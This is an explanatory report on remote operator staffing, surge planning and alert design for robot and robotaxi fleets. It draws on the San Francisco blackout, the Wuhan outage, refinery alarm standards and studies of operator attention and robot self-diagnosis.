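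This ratio is not comparable with the Coventry study's five to seven, because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not watch the cars. It also includes cars that were parked, charging or in the workshop. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour on average. That takes about 1,700 cars on the road at once at San Francisco's 22 km/h, or about 850 at the US average speed of 45 km/h.

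| What the ratio compares | Cars per person |
|---|---|
| Whole fleet and agents on duty | 43 |
| Cars on the road, by this estimate, and agents on duty | 12 to 25 |
| Whole fleet and all agents employed, by Goodall's shift pattern | 11 |

The mileage also limits how much help the cars can have needed. Seventy agents working without pause have 4,200 minutes per hour, so they could have spent an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each of Waymo's roughly 2,400 hourly rides. If the cars had asked for help as often as Cruise's did, each request could have taken at most 26 to 53 seconds on average. That is enough time to confirm a fact about the scene but far too little to read a log, so anyone who diagnoses a fault at Waymo probably does so outside this system.

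Goodall's model gives a far smaller number of people on duty. With all 3,000 cars on the road, one request per 397 hours and 5 minutes per request, the load is 0.6 of one person's time. Waymo may keep many agents in reserve, but the gap is so large that its cars almost certainly request help much more often than its test cars left automatic mode in 2018.

When Goodall reviewed the rules in 2020, no US state that regulated remote operation required one operator per vehicle. California required companies testing cars without a driver to have a licensed person who "engages and monitors" the vehicle, but did not specify whether that person could monitor several. Florida required remote operators to be in the United States and hold a US licence. A company could meet either rule and still have too few operators to help its cars when they needed it.

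### Work that a ratio leaves out

A ratio of robots to remote operators counts only one of the jobs involved in running a fleet. Wolf and colleagues propose a control centre that also has a fleet manager and a field operator, who goes to vehicles that remote help cannot move. In a small fleet, one person may do more than one of these jobs.

Site visits can add a lot of work. If one in twenty requests from the 200 robots leads to a 30-minute trip, then 100 requests an hour produce five trips, or 150 minutes of work, enough to keep two and a half people busy. Remote work already keeps five operators busy, so the visits would add 50% to the workload. The ratio also leaves out the engineers who later reconstruct failures from the recordings, as at Volvo and ABB.

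Some fleets have people beside the robots all day. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, spent more than 120 hours with delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. The robots seemed to travel alone, but field operators in ordinary clothes followed them with phones and controllers, adjusted their routes and speed, and fixed technical problems. In the morning, the operators drove them by hand to their waiting places. The company expected the operators to stay out of sight when a customer collected an order unless the customer had trouble. Counting only remote staff would have made this service look far more automatic than it was.

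The shops also took on work. Human couriers had come in to collect orders, but staff now had to carry the food outside and load it into the robots. They also had to watch an app separate from the till, enter preparation times and confirm deliveries. When an order was too big for one robot, they split it and called another. If they were slow to respond, the platform sent repeated alerts or called them automatically, and one worker who was alone at the counter could not keep up with the alerts.

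## Planning for many robots asking for help at once

Seven operators are enough for 200 robots only while requests are independent, as the Erlang C formula assumes. While they are, a busy quarter of an hour is followed by a quiet one, and the operators catch up. If a shared cause makes many robots need help at the same time (correlated demand), the operators may not catch up until that cause is gone.

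### How fast a queue grows

The 200 robots normally send 100 requests an hour, and seven operators who spend 3 minutes on each can answer 140. If a shared cause triples the requests to 300 an hour, the backlog at first grows by 160 an hour. The growth then slows because stopped robots send no new requests. After an hour, about 80 robots are stopped. The number levels off at about 107, when the 93 robots still working send only as many requests as the operators can answer. By then, a robot waits about 43 minutes before an operator starts helping it.

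If requests return to their normal rate after an hour, the operators still need about 75 more minutes to clear the backlog, because the robots they release soon start sending ordinary requests again.

Nineteen operators could answer 300 requests an hour with short waits, but the company would be paying for twelve more people than it needs on an ordinary day. Sharing operators between sites doesn't solve this. The pooled team of 56 for 2,000 robots can answer 1,120 requests an hour and normally gets 1,000. A rise of 12% uses up its spare capacity, while a separate team of seven can absorb a rise of 40%. If requests tripled at one of the ten sites, the total would reach 1,200 an hour, and robots at the other nine would have to wait too.

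### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, power failures hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. The main cause was a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

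Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline below also includes a text message from the mayor, taken from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

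| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo cars begin to meet dark signals, with no notable trouble at first | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and replies slow down | Waymo |
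| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters go to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars | Waymo |
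| 6–8 p.m. | The city gets its largest number of reports about stuck cars | SFMTA |

Cars already out when rides are suspended still have to return past the same dark signals, which probably helps explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. Passengers were another reason for the slow start. Waymo told a hearing in March that it had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The company had also found that the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

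Waymo told the March hearing that the rush of remote assistance requests had also delayed its answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also short of time, because the blackout had raised emergency calls by about 40%, most of them unrelated to driverless cars.

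### Two accounts of the same evening

Waymo reported 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. The regulator uses this term for stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of the events ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the cars in the remaining 63 or so cases, including some cars that had parked out of the way.

The 829 robotaxis in the area stopped more than 1,500 times, an average of nearly two stops each, though SFCTA describes this as more than 1,500 robotaxis stalling.

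Waymo warned against reading the number as a measure of its effect on traffic. Some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and the count can include cars held up at a congested merge. Waymo added that only an expert's review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected that stops shorter than two minutes can also cause long tailbacks. It said Waymo had left out the number of confirmation requests, the response times, how many cars had stalled at intersections and how long the stops lasted.

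The 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes each, so they add up to at least 53 hours. The total could be higher, because a two-hour stop counts the same as a two-minute one. Without the figure for an ordinary Saturday, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the stops the blackout caused.

The city's numbers are much smaller but include a comparison. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Seven of the 42 were Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers the count a serious underestimate because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. The count relied mostly on calls from the public, so it would not include a car that inconvenienced nobody.

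The accounts also differ on when the trouble started and how often emergency crews moved cars. Waymo put the rise in requests at about 5 p.m., but the city's dispatchers were already calling the hotline at around 3. Both could be right if the early cases had other causes, such as a car caught in traffic beside the burning substation. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city recorded at least four incidents in which crews moved cars. The city's higher figure is more believable, because a firefighter who pushes a car aside has no particular reason to tell the company.

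### Too few agents, or a badly run queue

Nearly all the stopped cars later drove on, so most of them were not broken. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

Rough arithmetic supports him. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the agents would have had about 58 hours of work. The 70 agents Waymo had on duty worldwide in February could have done that in less than an hour, and the crossings were spread over a day. The estimate leaves out failed crossings and repeated requests from the same car, and the agents also covered other cities. Even so, a simple shortage of people may not be the whole explanation.

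In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that companies may also lack good systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning requests once these exceed what the agents can handle. A badly run queue can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Smith noticed that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may free five cars by answering the one at the front of such a line first, since answering the one at the back frees none. Software that treats each car as a separate case cannot prioritize the front car. Smith was speculating, but Waymo said at the March hearing that it had since created a triage system for setting priorities.

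### Answering once for many cars

Waymo reported two changes to address the surge. An internal alert now goes off when requests about non-working traffic signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of questions they send.

The alert works because a shared cause produces many requests of the same type. Suppose the 200 robots normally send ten requests an hour about blocked crossings. Eight or more would arrive within the same ten minutes by chance only about once every three weeks. If a shared cause adds 200 such requests an hour, the eighth request arrives in just over two minutes.

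In San Francisco, such an alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the rise in requests and the suspension. Counting the dark signals would have given a much earlier warning, because the cars had been encountering them since noon.

Marking a region works because one person can determine once, for every car in the area, whether the power is out. Each car already has to judge for itself whether its intersection is clear at that moment. For the 200 robots, a regional answer has to remove more than 160 of the 200 extra requests an hour before the queue shrinks. If it removes fewer, the backlog still grows, but more slowly.

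However, a wrong answer now reaches every car at once. In Austin, one agent's mistaken "no" sent a single car past a school bus. If staff mark too large an area or forget to remove the mark when power returns, hundreds of cars act on false information. A second person should check the decision, which takes very little time for one regional answer but a great deal for hundreds of separate ones. The mark should also expire unless someone renews it.

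### What a car should do while it waits

Better queues shorten the wait, but a car still needs to do something safe while it waits. Smith argues that this behaviour determines the car's level of automation, which engineers grade from 0 to 5 on a scale by SAE International, a standards body. A level 3 system needs a person ready to take over when it asks, while a level 4 system has to reach a safe state without anyone's help. If a waiting car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would call it level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

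On this view, a company whose cars need a prompt answer to stay safe would be relying on its agents much as a level 3 car relies on the person at the wheel, and it would need enough agents for its busiest hour. Smith has also spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, because without one a car stopped in a traffic lane might qualify. Short pauses are harder to judge. A careful human driver also hesitates at a dark intersection, and Smith does not say how long a reasonable pause can last before it becomes a failure.

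When many robots stop at once, requests for help can go unanswered. During an outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service began to stop in the road at 8:57 p.m. Caixin Global (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000, and a traffic officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and he spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes.

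Police attributed the outage to a suspected system failure. A Chinese news article from July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports more specifically that the cars lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Several other vehicles then hit them from behind. Extra operators could not have helped, because they could not have reached the cars.

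Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars should ideally have pulled over. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle such a situation with its own systems when communication or remote assistance fails. The outage also hurt uninvolved companies because regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

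### When a whole city needs a driver

Before either outage, *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) compared the need for remote operators in a city-wide emergency with the supply. The scenario is based on Boston in 2013, when the authorities asked residents to stay indoors during the hunt for the marathon bombers. Goodall imagines a future in which every vehicle drives itself and many have no steering wheel. A government could then stop the vehicles by jamming their communications or marking roads as closed on digital maps, and the passengers would need remote drivers to get home.

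Goodall estimates that about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at an average moment. His earlier model, based on one five-minute request per 397 hours, gives 19,072 remote operators for the entire United States. If all those Boston vehicles needed help at once, there would be almost eight for each operator in the country.

The gap would be wider at first, because the 19,072 people work in shifts. With four people for each position, about 4,800 would be on duty. If each car needed only a five-minute answer, answering every car would take them more than two and a half hours, and the rest of the country would get no help in the meantime. If each passenger needed a remote driver for the whole trip, the people on duty could move about 3% of the cars at a time.

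On the other hand, cars today seem to ask for help far more often than once in 397 hours, so a real national workforce would be larger and the shortfall smaller. Jamming would also cut off the remote drivers, so their number would not matter.

### A plan for the 200 robots

A plan starts with a list of what could stop many robots at once. Two more cases from San Francisco belong on it. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes holiday gridlock that drained the batteries of idling cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported in November that cars were stuck on flooded streets.

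| Shared cause | Case | Would more remote operators have helped? | What reduces the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signals | San Francisco, December 2025 | Yes | One answer for the whole area |
| Lost connection | Wuhan, March 2026 | No | A safe default that needs no connection |
| Gridlock and empty batteries | San Francisco, July 2026 | Hardly, once the batteries were empty | Recalling cars while they have enough charge |
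| Flooded streets | San Francisco, November 2026 | Only for cars that could still move | Keeping cars off the road before the storm |
| Faulty launch | Chicago, August 2026 | Perhaps | Releasing a few robots at a time |

The next step is to estimate the size of each surge. A surge keeps n × r × s ÷ 60 extra operators busy, where n is the number of robots affected, r is the number of requests each sends per hour and s is the number of minutes each request takes. If a blackout affects 100 of the 200 robots, and each asks a one-minute question every ten minutes, the extra work occupies 100 × 6 × 1 ÷ 60, or 10, operators. Ordinary requests already keep five busy, so the total is 15, but the company has seven.

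Site visits need their own estimate. San Francisco had about 63 retrievals for 829 cars, and the same rate would mean about eight retrievals for 100 robots. At 30 minutes each, these would take one field worker four hours. Staff who answer the emergency services should be separate from other staff, or they will be busy with the surge when a fire crew calls.

Calling in extra operators helps only if they arrive quickly, because about 80 robots would be stopped after the first hour. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Having fewer robots on the street also reduces requests for help. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026)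 reports that on 18 November 2026 Waymo reduced its fleet as a storm approached and then paused service at about 11 a.m., but cars had still become stuck. Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo announced a pause in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

Third, for each cause, the company chooses a safe default for the robot to follow if nobody answers within a set time. A delivery robot might move to the edge of the pavement, away from doors and ramps, and it must be able to do so without a connection. The fleet needs a default too. With seven operators and 3 minutes per request, the queue averages less than one on an ordinary day, and a queue of 12 means a wait of about five minutes. The company could stop sending robots out when the queue reaches 12, and let the shift leader make that decision alone. If requests tripled, the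 queue would reach 12 in about five minutes.

Finally, the company has to rehearse, for example by sending its operators simulated requests at three times the normal rate, cutting the connection to a few robots in a safe place, and timing how long its emergency line takes to answer. SFMTA asked the regulators to require emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet, tabletop and road exercises with city agencies, and updated plans whenever a fleet or its service area grows. Waymo saw no need for the new rules to address the blackout, and pointed to its own improvements and its round-the-clock incident team.

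The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when San Francisco's dispatchers called it five times during an earlier emergency, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. A timed test call afterwards might have exposed the weakness six months before the blackout.

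## Designing alerts, displays and robots that need less diagnosis

Extra operators and better queues let a company answer more requests, and designers can also make each request quicker to handle. Better alerts, better displays and robots that investigate their own faults can all reduce the time an operator spends on raw logs, though the operator may get less practice at reading them.

### Deciding what deserves an alert

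Refineries and chemical plants had too many alarms long before robot fleets existed. Most of the remedies appear in ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. US safety bodies use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark when they investigate accidents, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*.

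*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a chemical engineering guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, adds that every alarm needs a defined response and that the operator must have time to carry it out before things get worse.

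A robot designer can apply this by writing down the operator's response to each event before deciding where the message goes:

| Event | Operator's response | Where the message goes |
|---|---|---|
| Battery low, robot already driving to its charger | None | Log |
| Scanner dirty but still working | None today | Maintenance list |
| Route blocked, robot waiting beside a wall | Suggest another route | Low-priority alert |
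| Position lost in a quiet corridor | Find the robot on camera and reset its position | Medium-priority alert |
| Position lost in a fire exit | Call someone on site to move it | High-priority alert |

The last two rows describe the same fault. A programmer who chooses a severity level for a log message can't know where the robot will be when the fault occurs, so the level alone can't determine the alert's priority.

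The guide also gives target rates for each operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. About 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If far more than 5% are high priority, either the plant is very unsafe or someone has set the priorities wrongly.

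These numbers suit control rooms. exida's *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room* quotes the standard's reasoning, which is based on the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the situation, correct it and check that the correction worked. The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that this takes about ten minutes.

Each of the seven operators who share 100 requests an hour from 200 robots gets about 2.4 requests every ten minutes. That would be a poor rate in a refinery, but these operators keep up because each request takes only 3 minutes. If each request needed a 9-minute diagnosis, one every ten minutes would fill 90% of an operator's time.

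The flood threshold needs the same adjustment. If a blackout tripled the requests, each operator would receive about seven in ten minutes but could answer only 3.3. The team would fall behind even though the rate was below the plant threshold for a flood. The IChemE guide tells other industries to calibrate the targets for themselves, and the trade magazine Chemical Engineering cautions that even the plant figures need more research on how operators perform.

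When a system already has too many alarms, the guide recommends starting with the "bad actors", the few that repeat often and unnecessarily. Engineers can then test proposed changes on the past month's alarms to see how many would have remained. A robot company can do this with its logs before changing what operators see. An operator can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

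### Five hours of alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to the regulator, HSE, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. HSE's investigation summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

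It lists other failings too. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Someone had modified the plant without assessing the consequences.

Fewer alarms would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the display would still have shown the shut valve as open. Robots can have the same kind of fault, as with the position-tracking software that discarded its good satellite fixes while every status read OK. To catch such a fault, a designer has to add an alarm that compares two sources, such as the valve's reported position and the flow through it.

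### Ten messages from one fault

Plants use three techniques to keep one fault from filling the screen with messages. Grouping collects related messages under a single alert. Suppression hides messages caused by an earlier fault. A first-fault display puts the earliest message at the top.

Suppose a delivery robot, number 31, stops in a hospital corridor and its software writes ten messages in about five seconds. This is an invented case:

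| Seconds | Message | Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Power board: scanner voltage low | WARN | Top line, as the first fault |
| 0.3 | Laser scanner: no data | ERROR | Second line |
| 0.4 | Obstacle detection: scan out of date | WARN | Hidden, because the scanner has no data |
| 0.5 | Safety monitor: protective stop | ERROR | Headline: the robot has stopped |
| 0.6 | Wheel control: speed command refused | WARN | Hidden, because of the protective stop |
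| 1.1 | Position tracking: estimate uncertain | WARN | Hidden, because the scanner has no data |
| 1.7 | Battery: temperature high | ERROR | Separate line, because no earlier message explains it |
| 2.2 | Route planner: no free path | ERROR | Hidden, because the scanner has no data |
| 3.4 | Delivery task: step timed out | WARN | Hidden, because of the protective stop |
| 5.2 | Fleet control: robot 31 is late | WARN | Hidden, because of the protective stop |

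The operator gets one alert with a headline and three lines. Without these techniques, one more message from any robot would have met the plant definition of a flood. Showing only the errors would have worked poorly, because it would have hidden the low-voltage message and kept the route planner's error.

The battery message is the most important one to handle correctly, because a failing battery can heat up slowly while its voltage sags, so it may be the root cause even though its message came seventh. A rule that hid every message within five seconds of the first fault would have removed the best clue, and a technician might have arrived with a new scanner cable. A safer rule hides a message only when a designer has written down why the earlier fault would produce it.

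Each rule also has to stop applying when the condition that justified it ends. If the scanner recovers and the planner still finds no free path, the operator should see the planner's message. The log keeps all ten messages for the engineer who investigates later. That engineer should be cautious about their order, because several are a tenth of a second apart and may have timestamps from different clocks.

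### What to put in the alert

An operator who opens the alert for robot 31 needs to know what to do and may also want to know why. In *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova tested which helps more. They asked 200 people recruited online to guide a robot with an arm through a simple job in a mock apartment, bringing a cup to the couch. The participants believed they were controlling the robot, but each choice played one of 285 recorded videos.

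The robot started with one of four problems: the objects were not in the places given in the task description, the robot went to the wrong place when ordered to move, a jug hid the cup, or several things had gone wrong at once. Participants could take up to 20 actions, chosen from a list of 17, and pick diagnoses from a list of 11.

There were ten groups of 20 people. One group got no advice. The other nine got suggested actions, suggested diagnoses or both, at an accuracy of 100%, 90% or 80%. The table shows which kinds of advice had a clear effect compared with no advice:

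| Result | Suggested actions | Suggested diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem within 20 actions | Large improvement | No clear effect | Large improvement |
| Choosing the best next action | Medium improvement | No clear effect | Medium improvement |
| Choosing a correct diagnosis | No clear effect | Small improvement | Medium improvement |

Suggested actions multiplied the odds of solving the problem by an estimated 6.6, and the two kinds together by 4.8. These estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 29 for actions alone.

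When the diagnosis suggestions were always right, the typical participant chose a correct diagnosis 86% of the time but the best next action only 50% of the time. People who did not know the robot could not always work out the best action from the cause. For example, when the robot kept going to the wrong place, they still had to find a command that happened to send it to the right one.

Participants did worse when the advice was 90% accurate than when it was 80% or 100% accurate. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the dip to overtrust, because people who get mostly good advice may stop checking it.

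The timing of the errors makes this hard to judge. Both noisy versions gave wrong advice at the second action, and the 80% version gave it again at the fifth, so anyone who finished in four actions got one wrong set of suggestions out of four with either version. With only 20 people in each group, some of the dip may also be due to chance.

Diagnoses seemed to reduce the harm. Judging only by the plots, people who got both a diagnosis and a recommended action may have avoided the dip at 90% accuracy, but the statistical model did not test whether the effect of accuracy depended on the kind of advice. The study also made the diagnosis and the action wrong at the same time. In a real system, one might be right while the other is wrong, and an operator who noticed the conflict could stop and check.

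Most participants had little experience with robots, and 166 of them dealt with one at most three times a year. An engineer would probably benefit more from a diagnosis. The study also measured only recovery, but whoever repairs the robot needs to know the cause. An alert for robot 31 could therefore give the action first, "Do not restart. Send a technician to check the battery and the scanner's power supply", and put the three lines of evidence underneath.

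### Alerts that take over the screen

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) studied how alerts affect the rest of an operator's monitoring. Twenty-two people, mostly students, supervised three or six simulated robots that followed planned paths across a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. If the participant didn't send it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped.

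Each participant did four sessions of two and a half minutes. In half of them, a list beside the map showed a warning icon for each drifting robot. In the other half, the list marked only robots that had stopped, so participants had to spot drift on the map. The researchers left out one person who chose to watch without intervening.

With six robots, the typical number of complete stops fell from two to none when the warnings were on, and participants reacted to a drifting robot about two seconds sooner. With three robots, they reacted one second sooner, but the number of stops did not differ significantly. Warnings raised the overall score only slightly, by about 170 points in a session where six robots could earn about 9,000.

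Warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said they then used the map mainly to redirect robots. One said they dealt with a warning, returned to the list and found that another robot had already gone off its path. From the interviews, Bahodi and colleagues conclude that people lost their overview, but they did not test what participants knew about the other robots. Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself so that they would not have to look back and forth.

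A drift every five seconds is 120 in ten minutes, twelve times the plant threshold for a flood. The participants coped because every warning had the same cause and the same remedy, which took a few clicks, so they had nothing to diagnose. The study is therefore good evidence for alerts that point to a robot with a familiar problem, but it provides little evidence about alerts for unfamiliar problems.

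Most participants also redirected robots by hand when they could have waited, as the novices did in CSIRO's tunnel study. Seventeen of the 21 said they preferred this, partly because they could not tell whether a robot would recover. One participant suggested showing the probability of recovery. A reliable estimate could help operators avoid stepping in needlessly.

### Where operators look

When an operator watches several camera feeds, a robot's actions can also draw their attention. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool for finding out which things do so. An eye tracker records where the operator looks while two robots work side by side on screen. The operator then replays some of the moments when their gaze moved and explains why they looked from one feed to the other. Language models sort the explanations into patterns, which the operator corrects, and a designer can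 use the result to adjust the display or the robots' behaviour.

Twelve people with no experience of such annotation tried it. Each watched eight minutes of recorded video, with three camera views per robot, from a kitchen, a living room or a search for a missing person in a hallway. The researchers gave each robot activity an attraction score:

attraction score = share of gaze shifts to the other robot that land on the activity ÷ share of the session that the activity takes up

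If a robot stood idle for 40% of the time but received only 20% of the shifts while idle, idling would score 0.5. Fine arm movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

Operators may miss a stuck robot because it usually stands still. One Attune participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something. In the Coventry study of driverless cars, by contrast, participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. They had been told to look for stuck cars, whereas the Attune participants only had to comment aloud on what they saw. An alert on the picture of a stopped robot would make noticing it depend less on what the operator finds interesting.

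Zhou and colleagues want designers to calibrate displays for each operator, but their evidence better supports calibrating for the task first. They measured how much participants agreed about which actions attracted attention, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.24 across all twelve participants, but between 0.54 and 0.70 within groups of four who had watched the same setting.

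The remaining differences between people may not reflect personal traits, because each person saw a different pair of video segments and some talked much more than others. The explanations are also uncertain, since one participant could not tell whether the replay had restored a memory or created a false one.

### Robots that test their own faults

A robot can do some of the diagnosis before it alerts anyone. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz gave a one-armed wheeled robot a graph that links 8 checks, 16 components and 10 faults. Checks compare what the robot expects with what it measures, for example whether the wheels turn as commanded. Components are parts such as the camera or the arm, and faults are conditions such as "camera obstructed".

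When a check fails, the robot works through a loop:

1. It follows the links from the failed check to every fault that could explain it.
2. It lists the actions that would trigger further checks on those faults. It drops any test whose result it already knows and any test that bears on all the remaining faults, since neither would narrow the list.
3. It prefers the test that bears on about half of the remaining faults. Whatever the result, about half of them drop out. If tests always split the list evenly, ten faults would need at most four tests.
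4. It performs the test, updates the graph and repeats.
5. When no useful test is left, it tries the remedies it knows for the remaining faults.

The researchers staged four failures while the robot was driving to a destination:

| Staged failure | What the robot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covered head camera | Held its gripper up to the camera and then in front of the laser scanner, and finally swept its arm past the camera | Cleared the camera and finished the trip |
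| Covered laser scanner, to simulate damage | Passed the camera test, then swept its arm past the scanner without effect | Ignored the scanner and finished at a much lower speed |
| Taped-over head sensor and a slowed left wheel | Tried to clear the sensor, then ignored it and corrected its steering | Finished, but less efficiently |
| Emergency stop | Tried several tests, which all failed because it could not move | Called for help |

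In the first case, the robot could not see its gripper, so either the camera or the arm might have been at fault. The scanner then detected the gripper, which ruled out a fault in the arm. No test could distinguish a broken camera from a blocked one, so the robot tried the only remedy it had.

The second case shows a weakness of this method. When a sweep of the arm did not clear the scanner, the robot concluded that the scanner was broken, but something was covering it. Driving slowly without it was still reasonable, but a technician who trusted the diagnosis would bring a new scanner when they only needed to uncover the old one. The robot should send the tests it ran and their results along with its conclusion.

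Thierauf and Scheutz gave four demonstrations on one robot, but did not measure a success rate or compare the robot with a simpler one. People had to specify the faults and remedies beforehand, and the researchers largely built the graph by hand. The method also assumes that faults are not intermittent, which excludes many loose cables. A robot that waves its arm in a busy corridor, or drives there without its main scanner, could be more dangerous than one that waits, so the company has to decide where it may do either.

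The strongest reason to let a robot run its own tests is that some evidence exists only while the fault is present. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz sorted the written reports of 445 dives by Sentry, an underwater research robot. A sensor that always fails in the middle of a dive may have been damaged by the depth or set to switch off after a certain time, and they found such questions hard to settle from the reports alone. A robot could switch the sensor back on during the dive to check whether it still works.

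In 192 of the dives (43%), at least one thing departed from the plan, yet 421 dives (95%) achieved their main goals. The figures don't separate recoveries by the robot's software from recoveries by its operators, so they don't measure self-repair. Hardware, software, the environment and human mistakes all contributed to the departures, and none caused a majority of them. A robot that can test only its hardware would therefore miss many of the causes.

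### The cases that remain

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* contains the main objection to designs that reduce diagnosis. Software that hides, explains or repairs familiar faults leaves people to diagnose the hardest ones, with less practice and little idea of what the machine has been doing.

The studies above contain a little evidence of this. Participants stopped monitoring the map after a few minutes with warnings. If Banerjee and colleagues are right about overtrust, advice that is usually good also makes people check less.

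The objection is weaker where a task is hard for a robot and easy for a person, such as picking up a dropped can. In the last of the four demonstrations, the robot ran every test it had and could not find the cause, but anyone standing beside it could see that someone had pressed the emergency stop. The objection still fully applies to faults like the trailer that finished dumping at an unsafe tilt.

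The effect of robots solving their own problems also depends on how the company adjusts its staff. Suppose the 200 robots make 100 requests an hour, of which 80 take a minute and a half each and 20 take 9 minutes each, for the usual total of 300 minutes of work. If the robots learn to solve the 80 easy ones, 180 minutes remain, and five operators give about the same waiting times as seven did before. Each operator now handles four hard cases an hour instead of about three. They get more practice at diagnosis but have no easy requests to let them recover between hard cases.

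Operators get almost no practice with rare faults. If 2,000 robots each have a particular fault once in ten years, the fleet has 200 cases a year. With 56 operators on duty and four people employed for each position, the company has 224 operators, so most would see the fault less than once a year. If the company sent every case to one specialist position, its four operators would each see about 50 a year, but cases would wait longer whenever the specialist on duty was busy.

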